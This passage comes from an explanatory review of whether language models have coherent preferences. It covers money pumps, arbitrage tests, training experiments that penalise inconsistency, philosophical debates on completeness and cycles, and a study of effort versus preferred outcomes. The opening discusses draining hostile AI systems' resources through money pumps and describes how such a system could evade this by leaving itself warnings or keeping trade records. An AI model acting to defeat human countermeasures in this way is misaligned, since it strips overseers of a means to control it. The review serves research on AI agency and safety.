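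Goldstein suggests that if advanced AI systems turned against people, people could use money pumps to take away the systems' resources. He adds that, at first, it wouldn't matter if the systems knew they could be exploited this way. He also suggests that shorter sessions might be safer, because a model's preferences could become more stable over a long conversation.

This defence could easily fail. A system that knew about the money pump could write a warning into the text at the start of each session, which would change the probabilities of its answers. It could also keep a record of its trades or leave them to an ordinary computer program. AI systems with large resources would have a strong reason to take such precautions, and people could not count on keeping every trade in a separate session.

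### How noise alone loses money

A trader doesn't need a preference cycle if the model's choices are random enough. Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time. A trader repeatedly offers it whichever item it doesn't have, for $1, and the fee doesn't affect its choices. When it holds B, it accepts A 60% of the time. When it holds A, it accepts B 40% of the time. In the long run it holds A for 60% of the offers and B for the other 40%, so the share of offers on which it pays is

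0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The trader makes an average of 48 cents per offer, even though there are only two options and the model's probability of choosing each one stays the same. A model that picks A with probability p accepts a share 2p(1 − p) of the offers, which falls to 18% at p = 0.9 and about 2% at p = 0.99.

Offers made in a circle can also take money from a model whose majority choices are perfectly transitive. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C with a probability of 0.7 each. The trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, repeating each offer until the model accepts. The model accepts the first swap 30% of the time and each of the others 70% of the time. On average, one trip around the circle takes

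1/0.3 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.7 ≈ 6.2 offers

and earns the trader $3, or about 48 cents per offer. With Goldstein's rankings, the model accepts each of the swaps 60% of the time.

| Model and offers | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein's rankings, offers in a circle | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| Transitive majority choices at 0.7, offers in a circle | $0.00 | $0.48 |
| Two options at 60–40, alternating offers | $0.00 | $0.48 |

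*The trader's average long-run gain per offer at $1 a swap, if the fee does not affect the model's choices.*

At a temperature of 1, then, Goldstein's cycle adds only 12 cents per offer to what the trader could make from noise. An experimenter who ran a money pump on a model and counted the payments might easily mistake random choices for a preference cycle. Alternating offers of two items would be a useful comparison, since they can't exploit a cycle of three. For a model that answers without reasoning, running the trades at a temperature of 0 would also help distinguish random choices from a cycle.

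Goldstein says that a sampling model is open to money pumps if it gives any probability to a second ranking. Such a model can lose money, but the amount may be tiny. He contrasts language models with an imaginary organism that maximises utility 95% of the time and chooses at random otherwise, which he allows could have beliefs and desires. The organism would pick the better of two options 97.5% of the time. At that rate, a trader could still collect $1 on about 5% of alternating offers if the fee didn't affect the organism's choices.

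In practice, the fee should affect them. We can include it by using the logit model that Buchanan and Foster applied to one-token choices. Let s be the size of the random variation in the model's valuations, in dollars, and f the fee. If the model picks A over B 60% of the time when swaps are free, it pays on a share of alternating offers equal to

1 / (1 + 1.083 × e^(f/s)).

The model accepts 48% of offers when the fee is zero, as before, and 25% when the fee f equals s, the measure of how much its valuations vary. The most profitable fee is about 1.26 × s, which earns the trader about 0.26 × s per offer. That is 26 cents if s is $1, but only about a quarter of a cent if s is 1 cent. So a trader can make almost nothing from a model that chooses 60–40 between two items if its valuations vary by only about a cent.

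Noise is more dangerous when one bad decision can cost a lot. Suppose a model rejects a terrible contract 99% of the time. A seller who can open a new session for each attempt has a 63% chance of at least one acceptance in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), without knowing anything about the model's preferences. Whoever runs the model can guard against this by limiting repeated offers or by requiring several independent acceptances before a contract becomes binding. If the model had to accept in three separate sessions, the seller's chance of success on each attempt would fall from one in a hundred to one in a million.

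### Losses that need no inconsistency

Models can also lose money in markets while choosing consistently. Suppose a seller will accept any price above $50 for an item, and a buyer will pay up to $100. A skilled buyer might get it for $55, while a weak one might pay $95. The weak buyer has done $40 worse, but it still prefers the item to the $95, and its preferences may fit a utility function perfectly. A weaker model could therefore lose money to a stronger one through poor bargaining, even if both passed every consistency test.

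False beliefs can be expensive as well. Suppose a contract pays $2 if a model completes a task and costs it $1 if it fails. A model that puts its chance at 60% expects to make 80 cents on average:

0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80.

If its real chance is 20%, it loses 40 cents on average:

0.2 × $2 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.40.

The model makes the right decision given its estimate, and would score perfectly on a test of whether its decisions follow from the probabilities it states. A seller who hides a defect exploits a buyer in a similar way, since the buyer pays a price that would be reasonable if the item worked.

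In a true money pump or Dutch book, the trader doesn't need to know more or bargain better than the model. Goldstein points out that the bookie in his casino game need not know anything the model doesn't. In the three-item money pump, too, everyone can see what each item is and what each swap costs. An experiment on exploitability should rule out these advantages. Otherwise a model may lose because of them, and the size of the loss would be weak evidence of how consistent it is.

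The person whose money a model is spending may care less about why it lost money than about how much it lost. Buchanan and Foster observe that people who let a model allocate their money also give authority to the preferences behind its choices. But different causes of loss call for different protections. A record of past trades can stop a money pump, but it won't help a model that pays $95 for something it could have bought for $55.

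## Whether training removes inconsistency

Keeping records of trades leaves a model's inconsistency in place, but training might remove it. According to the coherence argument, this can happen even if nobody intends it. Arbital's taxi passenger, for example, could stop riding in circles because training rewards good results. To test this prediction, researchers have to train a model for some other purpose and check whether it also becomes more consistent. Training a model specifically to be consistent shows how hard inconsistency is to fix, which is also relevant because Arbital's prediction depends on the fix taking few resources.

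### Contradictions from predicting text

A language model first learns to predict text, and even perfect prediction can lead it to contradict itself. Dragonevskiy proves this with a simple example. Suppose half of the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 60% of the formal text and 40% of the informal text. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a 60% chance in a formal session and a 40% chance in an informal one. In an informal session, a trader can pay the model 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The trader can then sell the ticket back for 60 cents in a formal session, gaining 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

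Training on more text would not remove this inconsistency, because both probabilities accurately predict what people write in each style. This is not a counterexample to the coherence argument, which is about pressure to get good results. Training that rewards correct forecasts should push the two probabilities together, because the style of a question does not affect whether the claim is true.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

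Rewarding accuracy also discourages contradictions within a single style. Suppose a model gives both an event and its negation a 60% chance, and training penalises squared errors. Exactly one of the two is true, so the total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Answering 50% to both would give a lower error, 0.50, whichever one is true. This improvement is small, and most of the reward comes from learning about the world. If the event really has a 90% chance, answering 90% and 10% reduces the average total error to 0.18.

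Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, measured a model's consistency before and after training of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The training set had about 52,000 questions based on news articles, such as which country would host the COP30 climate conference, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The reward never compared one forecast with another. For the news questions, the model gave its best answer and the probability that it was right. If it gave a probability of 80%, it earned a reward of 1.96 for a correct answer and lost 0.64 for a wrong one.

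The researchers then ran the ten arbitrage checks that o1-mini had often failed.

| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of one question | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| One event implies another | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Two events both happen | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| An event and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

*Average arbitrage profit in the experiment by Chandak and colleagues, for four of the checks and for all ten.*

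Average profit fell by 15%, with decreases on nine of the ten checks. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency fell by only 4%. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, but its detailed results don't support those figures.

This is some evidence for the coherence argument, since nobody was trying to make the model consistent. But it comes from one small model, which got worse at the simplest check. After training, the profit on that check was 0.063, which is what a trader could make if the model gave both an event and its negation a chance of about 62%. The equivalent figure before training was about 60%. This may be because most of the training questions asked only for the most likely answer, so the model got little practice at judging both an event and its negation.

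The choice of reward also matters. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and ignored the model's stated probabilities, those probabilities became so overconfident that the model would have scored better by always stating zero.

### When a better model is less consistent

Other training has improved a model's performance while making it less consistent. As a comparison for another experiment, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, only on yes-or-no questions about facts. Its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 86%, but the median sure profit from betting against the model on a statement and its negation also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331 per unit staked. In a repeat with ten training runs, this increase in profit was smaller than the variation between runs. The model also became less consistent about transitive relations, such as who is older than whom, and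 the repeat confirmed this result.

Greater confidence may be part of the explanation. If a model gives both a statement and its negation a 70% chance, a trader can make a guaranteed profit of 0.20 per unit staked. Training that makes the model more confident but no better at handling negation might raise both to 90%, which would double the profit to 0.40.

Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for squared errors on both statements and their negations. The median profit from negations fell to 0.118, half its level before any training. The profit from asking the same question in two formats did not fall. Training for accuracy therefore reduced the contradictions that directly affected the training score, but not the others.

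Evidence from other kinds of training is also mixed. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that small models became more coherent after further training on automatically generated text. But Song and colleagues found transitivity failures only in chat models, and Bini and colleagues found more human-like mistakes about preferences in newer models.

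### Correct answers or good guesses

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared training models on correct answers with training them on the guesses of an ideally consistent program. If pressure to perform were the best way to make models consistent, correct answers should be the better training data.

In each of the task's five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which flight the user wanted. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and there are 624 possible users. The program starts by treating all of them as equally likely. After each choice, it updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

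The researchers trained one copy of each model on the flights that users wanted and another on the program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

*Share of correct recommendations after five rounds in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. The program itself scored 81%, and random choice would score 33%.*

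The program's guesses were better training data than the correct answers, even though they contained more mistakes. In the early rounds, the correct answer depends on preferences the assistant can't yet infer, while the program's guess follows from the available evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest that copying the guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and update as it gets more evidence. They report that the skill carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping.

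Training on correct answers still made the models more consistent with Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Gemma's recommendations matched the program's. The original model matched it about as often as chance would, the copy trained on correct answers 69% of the time, and the copy trained on guesses 84%. Both trained copies did about as well when the researchers shuffled the earlier rounds, as they should, because the order of the evidence doesn't matter in this task.

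The researchers also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. In the copy trained on correct answers, these beliefs contained information that its recommendations didn't use. When the researchers replaced them with the other copy's beliefs, the first copy's recommendations moved closer to the program's but still didn't match them. So a model's internal beliefs can be more coherent than its choices suggest, a possibility Goldstein also raises. Training only on results may not remove this difference.

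### Penalising inconsistency directly

Andrews proposes using the tests themselves as a training signal. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate choice problems whose logical structure is known, such as related events or budgets with random prices.
2. Collect the model's answers, keeping it in one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch.
3. Compute a penalty from the answers. For probabilities this is the largest sure profit, and for purchases it is 1 minus the CCEI.
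4. Train the model to reduce the penalty, alongside its other training.

The penalty depends only on whether the model's own answers are consistent with each other, so nobody has to supply correct answers. It also falls gradually as the answers become more consistent. Suppose a model has $10 and buys (2, 4) when the prices are $1 and $2, and (4, 2) when they are $2 and $1. As in the earlier example, the CCEI is 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2. If the model bought (3, 3.5) and (3.5, 3) instead, each bundle would cost $9.50 at the other round's prices, and the penalty would be 0.05. If it bought equal amounts of both goods each time, the penalty would be zero.

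A third penalty covers investments, and can detect conflicts that GARP misses. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains and another pays $1 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost $1 and dry tickets cost $2, a model with $10 buys 2 rain tickets and 4 dry tickets. When the prices are swapped and it has only $2.50, it buys 1 rain ticket and half a dry ticket. These choices satisfy GARP, because the model couldn't have afforded the first bundle in the second round. But it bought more of the expensive ticket both times. No single set of beliefs would lead a risk-averse investor to do this, because the first purchase makes sense only if dry weather seems at least twice as likely as rain, and the second only if rain seems at least twice as likely as dry weather.

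Andrews does not report any training with these penalties. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the sure profit as a reward for a whole set of answers, since rewarding each answer separately does little to make a model take related events into account. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev object that the purchase penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that the CCEI is sensitive to the design of the test.

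Another approach is to put consistency into the training data. Researchers created 50,000 artificial consumers, each making 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, a program drew random bundles until it found one that kept the consumer's choices consistent with GARP. The researchers trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, on this data. They then showed it 35 choices by each of 154 real people and asked it to predict later ones. The trained model's average error was 31% lower than the original model's for the next choice, and 17–18% lower over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices.

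Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so training on consistent data helped the model predict the choices of a mostly inconsistent group. But the researchers didn't compare this with a copy of the model trained on artificial purchases that violated GARP. Some of the gain may have come from learning that the consumers always spent their whole budget, which has nothing to do with consistency.

### Training against a betting opponent

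Dragonevskiy trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to avoid sure losses. During training, the model answered factual questions while a simulated trader bet against its probabilities. The trader looked for contradictions between the probabilities the model gave to a statement and its negation, and between its answers to the same question in two formats. Training penalised the model for wrong answers and for the trader's profit.

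The first version nearly eliminated the profit a trader could make from a statement and its negation, but it reduced accuracy. In two of the four runs, the model's probabilities became consistent without reflecting which statements were true. Some settled at 50% for both a statement and its negation, which leaves a trader nothing to exploit. Others moved to extremes that were consistent with one another but factually wrong.

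The second version added the penalty for squared errors, reduced the weight on the trader's profit, and kept the best version of the model from each run.

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and trader | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 85% |
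| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% | 91% |

*Results for Qwen2.5-1.5B in the experiments by Dragonevskiy. The last column comes from a separate experiment with ten runs, in which training on facts alone gave accuracies of 83% and 94%.*

Training a model to be consistent need not reduce its accuracy, but the result depends on how the model is trained. With the same settings, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model dropped to 51% accuracy on facts. Four later runs that weighted the penalties differently avoided this drop, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

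### Consistent on familiar problems

A penalty can only affect the problems that appear in training, and a model may learn a simple rule that avoids it. In budget tasks, spending half the money on each good always gives a penalty of zero. A model could learn to do this for prompts that look like economics exercises but choose as it did before when it buys groceries for a customer. It would then pass any new test written in the style of the training problems.

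Dragonevskiy found a mild version of this in Phi-3.5, a model from another family. Training almost eliminated the trader's profit from negations that began "it is not the case that", leaving a median of 0.000008. The median was 0.0052 when the prompt used "it is false that" instead, still far below the 0.126 for a copy trained without the trader, so most of the improvement carried over. Transfer to other kinds of problem was uneven. Qwen2.5-1.5B became more consistent about transitive relations, on which the trader had never bet, but the first version was no more consistent than the original model about whether two statements were both true.

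Andrews suggests finding gaps like these by having a second model invent new problems based on where the first has failed. Dragonevskiy tried a simpler form of this, in which a small network learned to pick profitable bets from a pool that also contained worthless ones. By the end it put about 75% of its stakes on the profitable bets, up from about half. But it could only choose from bets prepared in advance, while a real trader could invent new ones.

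### Consistent in pursuit of what?

A model that is consistent on every problem could still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a company uses a model to buy supplies, and the model spends the whole budget on one supplier's products whatever the prices. Its purchases satisfy GARP, so its penalty is zero, the same as for a model that buys what the company needs. Andrews accepts this and proposes adding the penalties to training on human feedback, which can favour one goal over another.

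Once a model passes the tests, researchers could look for the utility functions that fit its choices and check whether any of them are acceptable. But a finite set of choices usually fits many functions, and these may differ in situations the tests didn't cover. If the model's goals were harmful, making it consistent would remove the weakness that Goldstein hoped people could use to take resources from hostile AI systems.

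## Whether the tests measure what the coherence argument predicted

Developers can make a model more consistent by penalising inconsistency in training. Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether ordinary losses would also make capable agents more consistent. Their objections show what a good test of the coherence argument would need.

### Coherence as a pressure

The coherence argument is easiest to defend if it claims only that losses push agents towards consistency. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this could happen: an inconsistent agent might reform itself, its designers or a selection process might reform it, or consistent agents might outcompete it.

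One of her examples is an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for morning classes they can't attend, when $5 would have bought ordinary access. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this. If it instead wants its user to have both money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently at each step, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

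Grace expects such changes to leave an agent's aims mostly intact. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on a number in between. It is much less likely to start valuing an elaborate sequence of trades that would justify its past behaviour. The changed agent pursues roughly the same things with less waste, so Grace thinks pressure towards consistency is also pressure towards pursuing goals effectively.

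Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that there is "non-zero pressure" on advanced AI to become more coherent, provided it already has some minimal goals.

Grace also leaves open whether an inconsistent agent should want to reform. In the three-item money pump, the agent preferred each new item to the dollar it paid. To stop the losses, it has to give up one of its three preferences, and by its current standards any of these changes would make some future choice worse. The people whose money it spends just want the waste to stop. Developers can retrain a language model and customers can replace it, so pressure from people is probably more important for these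 systems than pressure from their own preferences.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who argues that we can't infer anything about how an agent will behave from its consistency alone. Even a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximises some utility function perfectly. We can assign 1 to whatever the robot in fact does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation includes the entire history of the world so far. The agent in the money pump also maximises a utility function if it wanted to own A, C, B and then A again, and to finish $3 poorer. Such preferences can be reasonable. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because she wanted the trip.

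Shah concludes that coherence arguments by themselves cannot show that advanced AI will be dangerous, since a robot that only twitches can count as coherent without seeking resources or resisting being switched off. Grace agrees that such an agent is possible but considers it unlikely, because AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, and become more consistent about those.

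An agent can fail GARP even if any behaviour maximises something, because the experimenter decides what counts as the same option. A bundle of 2 units of one good and 4 of another is the same bundle in every round. The utility function may depend only on the quantities, whereas Shah's functions may use anything, including the round.

In the worked violation, an agent with $10 buys (2, 4) at prices of $1 and $2, and (4, 2) at prices of $2 and $1. No single function of the quantities explains both purchases. If the function may change between rounds, we can simply let the utility of a bundle be its cost at that round's prices. For a bundle (a, b), this gives

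a + 2b in the first round and 2a + b in the second.

Both functions rise when the agent gets more of either good. Each purchase has a utility of 10, and the agent could not have afforded anything with a higher utility. The same method explains any purchases that use up the budget, so every random chooser in the simulations by Chen and colleagues would pass, instead of one in a thousand.

Fixing the options also lets us calculate what the agent lost. It spent $20 and got 6 units of each good in total. For the same money, it could have bought (4, 3) in the first round and (3, 4) in the second, for a total of 7 units of each. If it wants more of both goods and doesn't care which round they came from, its purchases were a dominated strategy.

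That condition assumes something about what the agent wants, and Shah is right that the purchases can't confirm it. Yudkowsky makes a similar assumption in his article for Arbital. He allows that an agent may prefer one particular apple to another, and asks only that it trade consistently once we know what it wants. When an assistant acts for someone else, we can judge its purchases by what that person wants. Suppose you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your assistant buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Grace observes that the assistant may be consistent, but the two of you together could have done better.

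### An agent that leaves two things unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the "coherence theorems" that the argument's defenders often cite, and found that none of them proves the defenders' claim that an agent risks adopting dominated strategies unless it acts like an expected utility maximiser. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't address whether an agent that violates one of the four axioms loses anything. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.

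Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents who violate the axioms can be led into a guaranteed loss, but they rest on assumptions about how agents choose. Even Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms, has only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a fixed sum to avoid a risk, however small, but this is not a guaranteed loss. Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume it.

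Suppose an agent owns a painting and can't rank it against a violin. It also can't rank the violin against the painting minus $50. A trader offers the violin in exchange for the painting, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer the painting. The trader then offers the painting back in exchange for the violin and $50, and the agent may accept again because it doesn't prefer the violin to the painting minus $50. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with its original painting and $50 less.

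Thornley's rule prevents this by forbidding the agent to choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent took the violin, it turned down the painting. The painting minus $50 is worse than the painting alone, so the agent refuses the second trade and keeps the violin. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it didn't prefer the painting minus $50 to the violin. If the trader had offered the painting back for free, or with an extra $20, the agent could have accepted.

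No utility function describes this agent. It has no preference between the violin and the painting, or between the violin and the painting minus $50, so all three would need the same utility. But it prefers the painting to the painting minus $50.

Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and that it can reason backwards from the last one. Without this knowledge, it might give up the painting and later be offered only things worse than the painting, all of which the rule would forbid it to choose. A language model would also need a record of what it turned down in earlier sessions.

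An agent that follows the rule can even pass GARP without being able to rank every pair of options, so a perfect score doesn't show that its ranking is complete. Suppose it wants more of both goods but can't otherwise rank bundles, and it buys (2, 4) in the first round of the worked example. It can't then buy (4, 2) in the second round, because (4, 2) is worse than (4, 3), which it turned down in the first. If it spends its whole $10 in the second round, it can buy at most 3⅓ units of the first good. Any purchase below this limit satisfies GARP together with the first purchase.

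### When foresight makes things worse

An agent with cyclic preferences is in more trouble than one with unranked options. It can escape the simple three-item pump by looking ahead, but Gustafsson describes another pump that works because the agent looks ahead. The agent owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The trader announces three offers in advance:

1. The agent can pay $1 to keep A and end the trading.
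2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B and end the trading.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C or keep A.

At the third offer the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept the second offer. This means that refusing the first offer would leave it with B. If the agent prefers A minus $1 to B, it pays the dollar, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of this kind can cost the agent more than a million dollars, as long as small changes in its wealth don't alter its preferences.

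A model that considered each offer by itself would do better in this series. It would refuse B because it would be paying for something it already owned, then accept C and finish without paying anything. Yet the same model would lose $3 in the simple pump. To measure exploitability, an experimenter should therefore try both kinds of series and, in this one, tell the model about the later offers.

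### Sticking to a plan

The agent could also plan from the start to refuse all three offers. Gustafsson replies that when the third offer comes, the agent will still prefer C to A. That preference already takes into account everything the agent cares about, so refusing C would be irrational. The agent could change its preferences to fit the plan, but then they would no longer be cyclic. He writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He also considers an agent that dislikes being exploited. He argues that in the simple pump, the chance to keep A for free has gone by the time the agent makes its last choice, so it is a sunk cost, and caring about it for its own sake is irrational.

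Gustafsson's case for completeness depends on the same reasoning. Suppose the owner of the painting knows that a trader will make up to four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. It can keep the painting for $1.
2. It can keep the painting for $2.
3. It can swap the painting for the violin.
4. It can swap the painting and $1 for the violin.

The agent keeps the painting for free if it refuses all four offers. But it has no preference at the fourth offer, so it might accept. Refusing the free violin at the third offer therefore risks paying $1 for it later, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the violin, so a cautious agent would take the free violin. At the second offer, the agent might pay $2 for the painting or go on to get the violin. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a $2 payment and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to keeping the painting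 and paying $1, so a cautious agent pays the $1.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids the payment. If it has refused to pay $1 for the painting, it won't later pay $2, and if it has refused the free violin, it won't later pay for it. It can therefore refuse the first offer, knowing that it will keep all of its money and end up with either the painting or the violin. Gustafsson considers a closely related rule, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that this rule would block his argument if rationality required agents to follow it, but he sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan when the agent has no preference either way.

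This dispute matters less for predicting what AI systems will do. A developer who wants an assistant to stop losing money can give it Thornley's rule whether or not rationality requires the rule. The assistant can then leave options unranked without losing money, so no loss pushes it towards ranking them. By contrast, a plan that protects an agent with cyclic preferences makes it refuse something it prefers at the time. The coherence argument therefore gives us more reason to expect that capable agents will lack cyclic preferences than that they will rank all their options.

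Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that exploitation in all these cases depends on the agent making its decisions separately. An agent that chose its responses to the whole series together would never choose a guaranteed loss, assuming it is competent at logic and mathematics and prefers to be better off. This is fairly easy when the offers arrive at once, but hard when they are spread over time. Rabinowicz therefore treats consistency as a safeguard for agents that have to decide one thing at a time. A company that runs a model in thousands of separate sessions is in this position. The experiment by Andrews and Sarkar fits his account, since asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all of the trader's profit.

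### How the tests compare with the argument

The prediction applies most directly when a single agent makes all the choices, loses something it values by being inconsistent, knows what choices are coming, can refuse, and can learn from a loss. Most of the tests meet few of these conditions.

| Test | Real stakes | One agent across the choices | Awareness of the sequence | Freedom to decline | Chance to learn from loss |
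|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget tasks | No, the goods are imaginary | When rounds share a session | When all rounds are in one prompt | No, the model divides a fixed budget | No |
| Pairwise choices | No | Usually separate prompts | No | Rarely | No |
| Rewording and pricing | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Stated probabilities | No, nobody places the bets | When questions share a session | When questions share a prompt | No, researchers assume the model accepts | No |
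| Showing a model its preference cycle | No | The model is told the choices are its own | Only after the choices | It can decline to change | It can say that it would change |
| Training against a simulated trader | Losses count against it in training | One model, across many prompts | No | No | Yes, through training |

*How the tests compare with the conditions of the coherence argument.*

Some conditions matter more for some of the ways Grace describes than for others. An agent has to recognise a loss to reform itself, but a developer can remove an inconsistency that the model hasn't noticed. Training therefore provides the most relevant evidence so far, especially the experiment in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded accuracy and never penalised inconsistency.

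The test that offered models contracts is the most realistic of the tests without training, because the models could decline, but it can provide little evidence about preference cycles.

A better experiment would give several models a purchasing budget for several months and let them keep notes. Traders would offer them both the simple swaps and the announced series, and the models could refuse any offer. For half of the models, the experimenter would delete the notes after each trade. If only the models that kept their notes stopped losing money, learning from losses would be the likely cause. The experimenter would also have to check whether those models' preferences had changed or they had adopted a rule against buying things back.

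### Failing without losing, passing without wanting

The owner of the painting would do badly on several of these tests. If it called the painting and the violin incomparable, it would fail the completeness test of Tak and colleagues. In a forced choice, suppose it picks at random whenever it has no preference. It always picks the painting over the painting minus $50, and picks each of them over the violin half the time. If an experimenter asks each question once, the answers form a cycle with probability

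1 × ½ × ½ = ¼,

which is the same rate as for coin flips. Asking many times wouldn't help. The painting minus $50 beats the violin half the time, and the violin beats the painting half the time, so weak stochastic transitivity requires the painting minus $50 to beat the painting at least half the time. It never does. The probabilities do fit the mixture model, because the agent behaves as if it ranked the violin first half the time and last the other half. Yet if it follows Thornley's rule and knows what offers are coming, no trader can pump it for money.

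A high score can be just as misleading. A model that always spends half its budget on each good passes GARP perfectly, even if it has no use for either. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted seem more meaningful because they rank outcomes someone could care about, such as lives saved, although the models never had to do anything to bring those outcomes about.

### Do models try harder for outcomes they prefer?

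*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, would do better work for an outcome they ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted its utilities by the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so by the usual standard these models had coherent preferences.

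The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models compared 8,400 pairs of entries, one from each version, and judged which was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

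| First version | Second version | Pairs won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make a great effort | Not told to | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

*Results of the experiments by Zhou and Ackerman, leaving out ties.*

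The promised outcome made no reliable difference to quality for any model on any task, but telling the model to make an effort made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't change the result, and larger differences in utility didn't lead to larger differences in quality.

The models evidently weren't trying their best in both versions, because they did better when urged to try harder. A model that wanted every outcome on the list might have tried its best in both, since saving a few lives is worth an effort even if saving many is better. The models also did no better when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives than when the prompt mentioned no prize.

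This comparison has some limits. Zhou and Ackerman chose writing tasks after finding that a similar appeal for effort didn't improve scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so the large effect of the appeal is partly due to how they chose the tasks. In one exception to the null result, the high-ranked outcome won more often at the very largest differences in utility, but only for policies, and apparently because the models did worse work for policies they disliked. The study also left out the most capable models because of their cost.

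A more serious objection is that the models may have recognised the scenario as fake. If a model doesn't believe that a sponsor will save anyone, it has no reason to work harder, however much it values human lives. The researchers reply that harmful outcomes presented in the same kind of prompt did affect the models' work. They also found that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to take the scenario at face value.

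The first reply is weaker than it looks, because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and this training may affect a model's work whenever a prompt mentions one, whether or not the model thinks the project is real. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, but a milder reluctance could have affected the remaining answers. The evidence from written reasoning is more relevant, although a model can doubt a story without writing that it does. In a stronger test, the experimenter would promise something they can deliver, such as a small donation to a charity, and show the model receipts from earlier rounds.

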